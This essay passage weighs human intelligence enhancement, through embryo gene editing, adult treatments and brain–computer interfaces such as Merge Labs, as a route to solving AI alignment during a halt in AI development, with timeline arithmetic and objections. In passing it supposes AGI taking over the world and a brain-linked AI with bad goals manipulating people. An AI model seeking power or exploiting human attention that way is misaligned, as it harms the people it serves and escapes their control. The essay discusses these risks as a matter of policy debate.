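Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the limit for adult gene editing at two or three standard deviations. That gain would raise an outstanding scientist with an IQ of 145 to between 175 and 190, perhaps enough for Yudkowsky and Soares but not for Benson-Tilsen. Such a scientist might gain less, however, because they probably have many of the useful variants already.

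He dismisses smart drugs, brain training and note-taking software as too weak. Brain emulation might be powerful enough, but he thinks it is harder than the other methods and more likely to distort a person's values. He also thinks that even partial success could help someone build a dangerous AI.

A commenter on Tsvi's overview, who had researched enhancement for several years, thought transplants would be even harder than Tsvi supposed, because misconnected neurons cause more trouble than missing ones. Sandberg had made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 1999. The commenter saw more potential in brain–computer interfaces, but had left the field to work on alignment because they thought there was not enough time for even one generation of enhanced children.

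### How long the halt would have to last

In a reply to comments on his essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion, researchers might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in 5 or 10 years. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, expects 15 to 30 years. His plan would enhance people on a much larger scale and would need artificial wombs as well as laboratory-grown eggs. Both men's estimates leave about 20 years for the children to grow up:

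- Benson-Tilsen: 2026 + 5 to 10 + 20 = 2051 to 2056.
- Beren: 2026 + 15 to 30 + 20 = 2061 to 2076.

The first enhanced people would start work in these years. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a large number of them might then need years or decades to solve alignment. By comparison, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is at most 8 percent of the shortest of these waits.

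Methods for enhancing adults might not be much faster than reprogenetics. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026) points out that geneticists can learn from the billions of people already living, while someone who tries a new brain treatment may wait a year for one result. Researchers can use animals to test whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. The essay concludes that adult enhancement will probably take decades too, unless a government funds an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

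The essay still argues for starting now. Suppose AGI, meaning an AI with general intelligence that would probably take over the world, has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which is 13 percent after 40 years and 8 percent after 50. If enhanced people could remove the danger, having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would save the world in about 5 percent of cases. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, that figure would fall to about 1 percent.

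By the same formula, a short pause would achieve little. If the wait for enhanced people is 25 years, the shortest estimate, they have a 28 percent chance of arriving before AGI when AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and a 7 percent chance when AGI's yearly chance is 10 percent. A two-year pause raises these figures to 31 and 9 percent. In late 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years, equivalent to a constant yearly chance of about 7 percent.

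Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan to enhance people cannot work while AI companies keep racing. Their essay describes enhancement as "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They want AI development halted first, for as long as the enhancement work requires.

### Merging with AI instead of waiting

Some technology leaders would rather connect people to AI as it improves, which would not require a halt. When Elon Musk presented Neuralink's technology in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough brain interface would let them come along.

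Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a different reason in *The Merge* (2017). He expected conflict if people and AI both wanted to be the dominant species, so he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media affects how they feel. The merger might eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or people might just become very close friends with a chatbot.

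This argument assumes that a close connection gives people and AI the same interests. Altman's own example suggests otherwise. He complained in the essay that he had become addicted to the internet and that its algorithms were extremely hard to resist. A direct link to the brain could give an AI with bad goals even more influence.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* (2026). Chowdhry's *Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* says that brain interfaces will give everyone a natural way to interact with AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes the company's plan to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by methods such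 as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue. If this worked, it would avoid the neuron death that electrodes cause, and healthy people might be more willing to use it, but it would not make the brain itself think faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares like brain interfaces but do not think they can let people keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they imagine engineers in 1908 trying to build a cyborg horse that could compete with the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but cars would be far ahead by the time anyone finished it. Similarly, a person who could control ten computers by thought could not compete with an AI that controlled a million and worked ten thousand times faster. They also share Bostrom's worry that AI researchers might be the first to exploit discoveries about the brain.

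Other critics object to the goal itself. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean human extinction. The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 essay with a May 2026 post in which he said OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Altman could answer that people who choose to change have not died out, but this would not reassure anyone who had to merge to keep a job or defend a country.

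### Objections to enhancing people first

A halt lasting decades may not hold. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2001 that a ban would pass the lead to countries and individuals who ignored it. MIRI says it changed its mind partly because politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected in 2023. It still considers such policies very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knows of. Inspectors could find the large data centers used to train today's systems, but Benson-Tilsen notes that people can do theoretical AI research on ordinary computers. A halt might therefore stop the most immediate danger while people kept developing ideas for the next kind of AI.

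*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the best reasons Benson-Tilsen could find against his own plan, including some he does not believe. One is that enhancement could help AI developers more than the people trying to restrain them. AI development offers high salaries and interesting puzzles, and a thousand clever people can each try a different experiment. Alignment offers fewer useful experiments, and researchers may have to understand every earlier failure before they can contribute. Regulation depends heavily on persuasion and negotiation, which cleverness may speed up only a little.

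One commenter on the essay noted that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen said this kind of doubt about people's strategic judgment was probably his most important uncertainty. He still expects enhancement to be valuable overall, because smarter people might find ways to keep a ban in force or solve the problems that make AI attractive. But the people who built today's AI are also unusually intelligent, which supports the commenter's doubt.

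Unequal access is another worry. A newcomer who read Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's overview said they were terrified that only a small part of the world would get the technology and that the gap between rich and poor would grow. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a strong moral case for making it available to everyone, and that trying to give it only to good people would be impractical and unfair. Beren guesses that each enhanced child would cost about $100,000. At that price a trillion dollars would pay for ten million children, so a rich government could offer it widely, but most families could not afford it on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a smaller group of visibly altruistic people working in a carefully designed institution, but admit it is reasonable to fear that such a group would seize power.

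Geneticists and disability scholars have objected to the methods themselves. In January 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues modeled how editing many genes in an embryo might prevent disease. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in *Nature* that embryo editing was unsafe and unproven even for that purpose. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, had argued that prenatal testing for disability treats a single trait as more important than everything else about a future child. Selecting for IQ is open to the same objection, particularly from people with intellectual disabilities. Benson-Tilsen concedes that a child cannot consent, but thinks parents could also choose genes for good health and sanity. Those choices might benefit the child, but they do not answer Asch's objection.

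Enhancement might also make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Researchers can select for IQ because they can measure it, but they have no comparable test of wisdom. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if enough people are enhanced, some of them will also be wise. That is more plausible for a large population than for a small team, but a large population would also include more people who are both brilliant and reckless.

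Beren goes further and argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Developers can copy an AI, monitor some of its reasoning, restore an earlier version and run thousands of experiments on it. They can do none of this with a person. His objection is strongest against creating millions of people with IQs of 300 and letting them run the economy. It is weaker against creating a few researchers slightly more intelligent than Einstein, whom other people could still understand and outvote.
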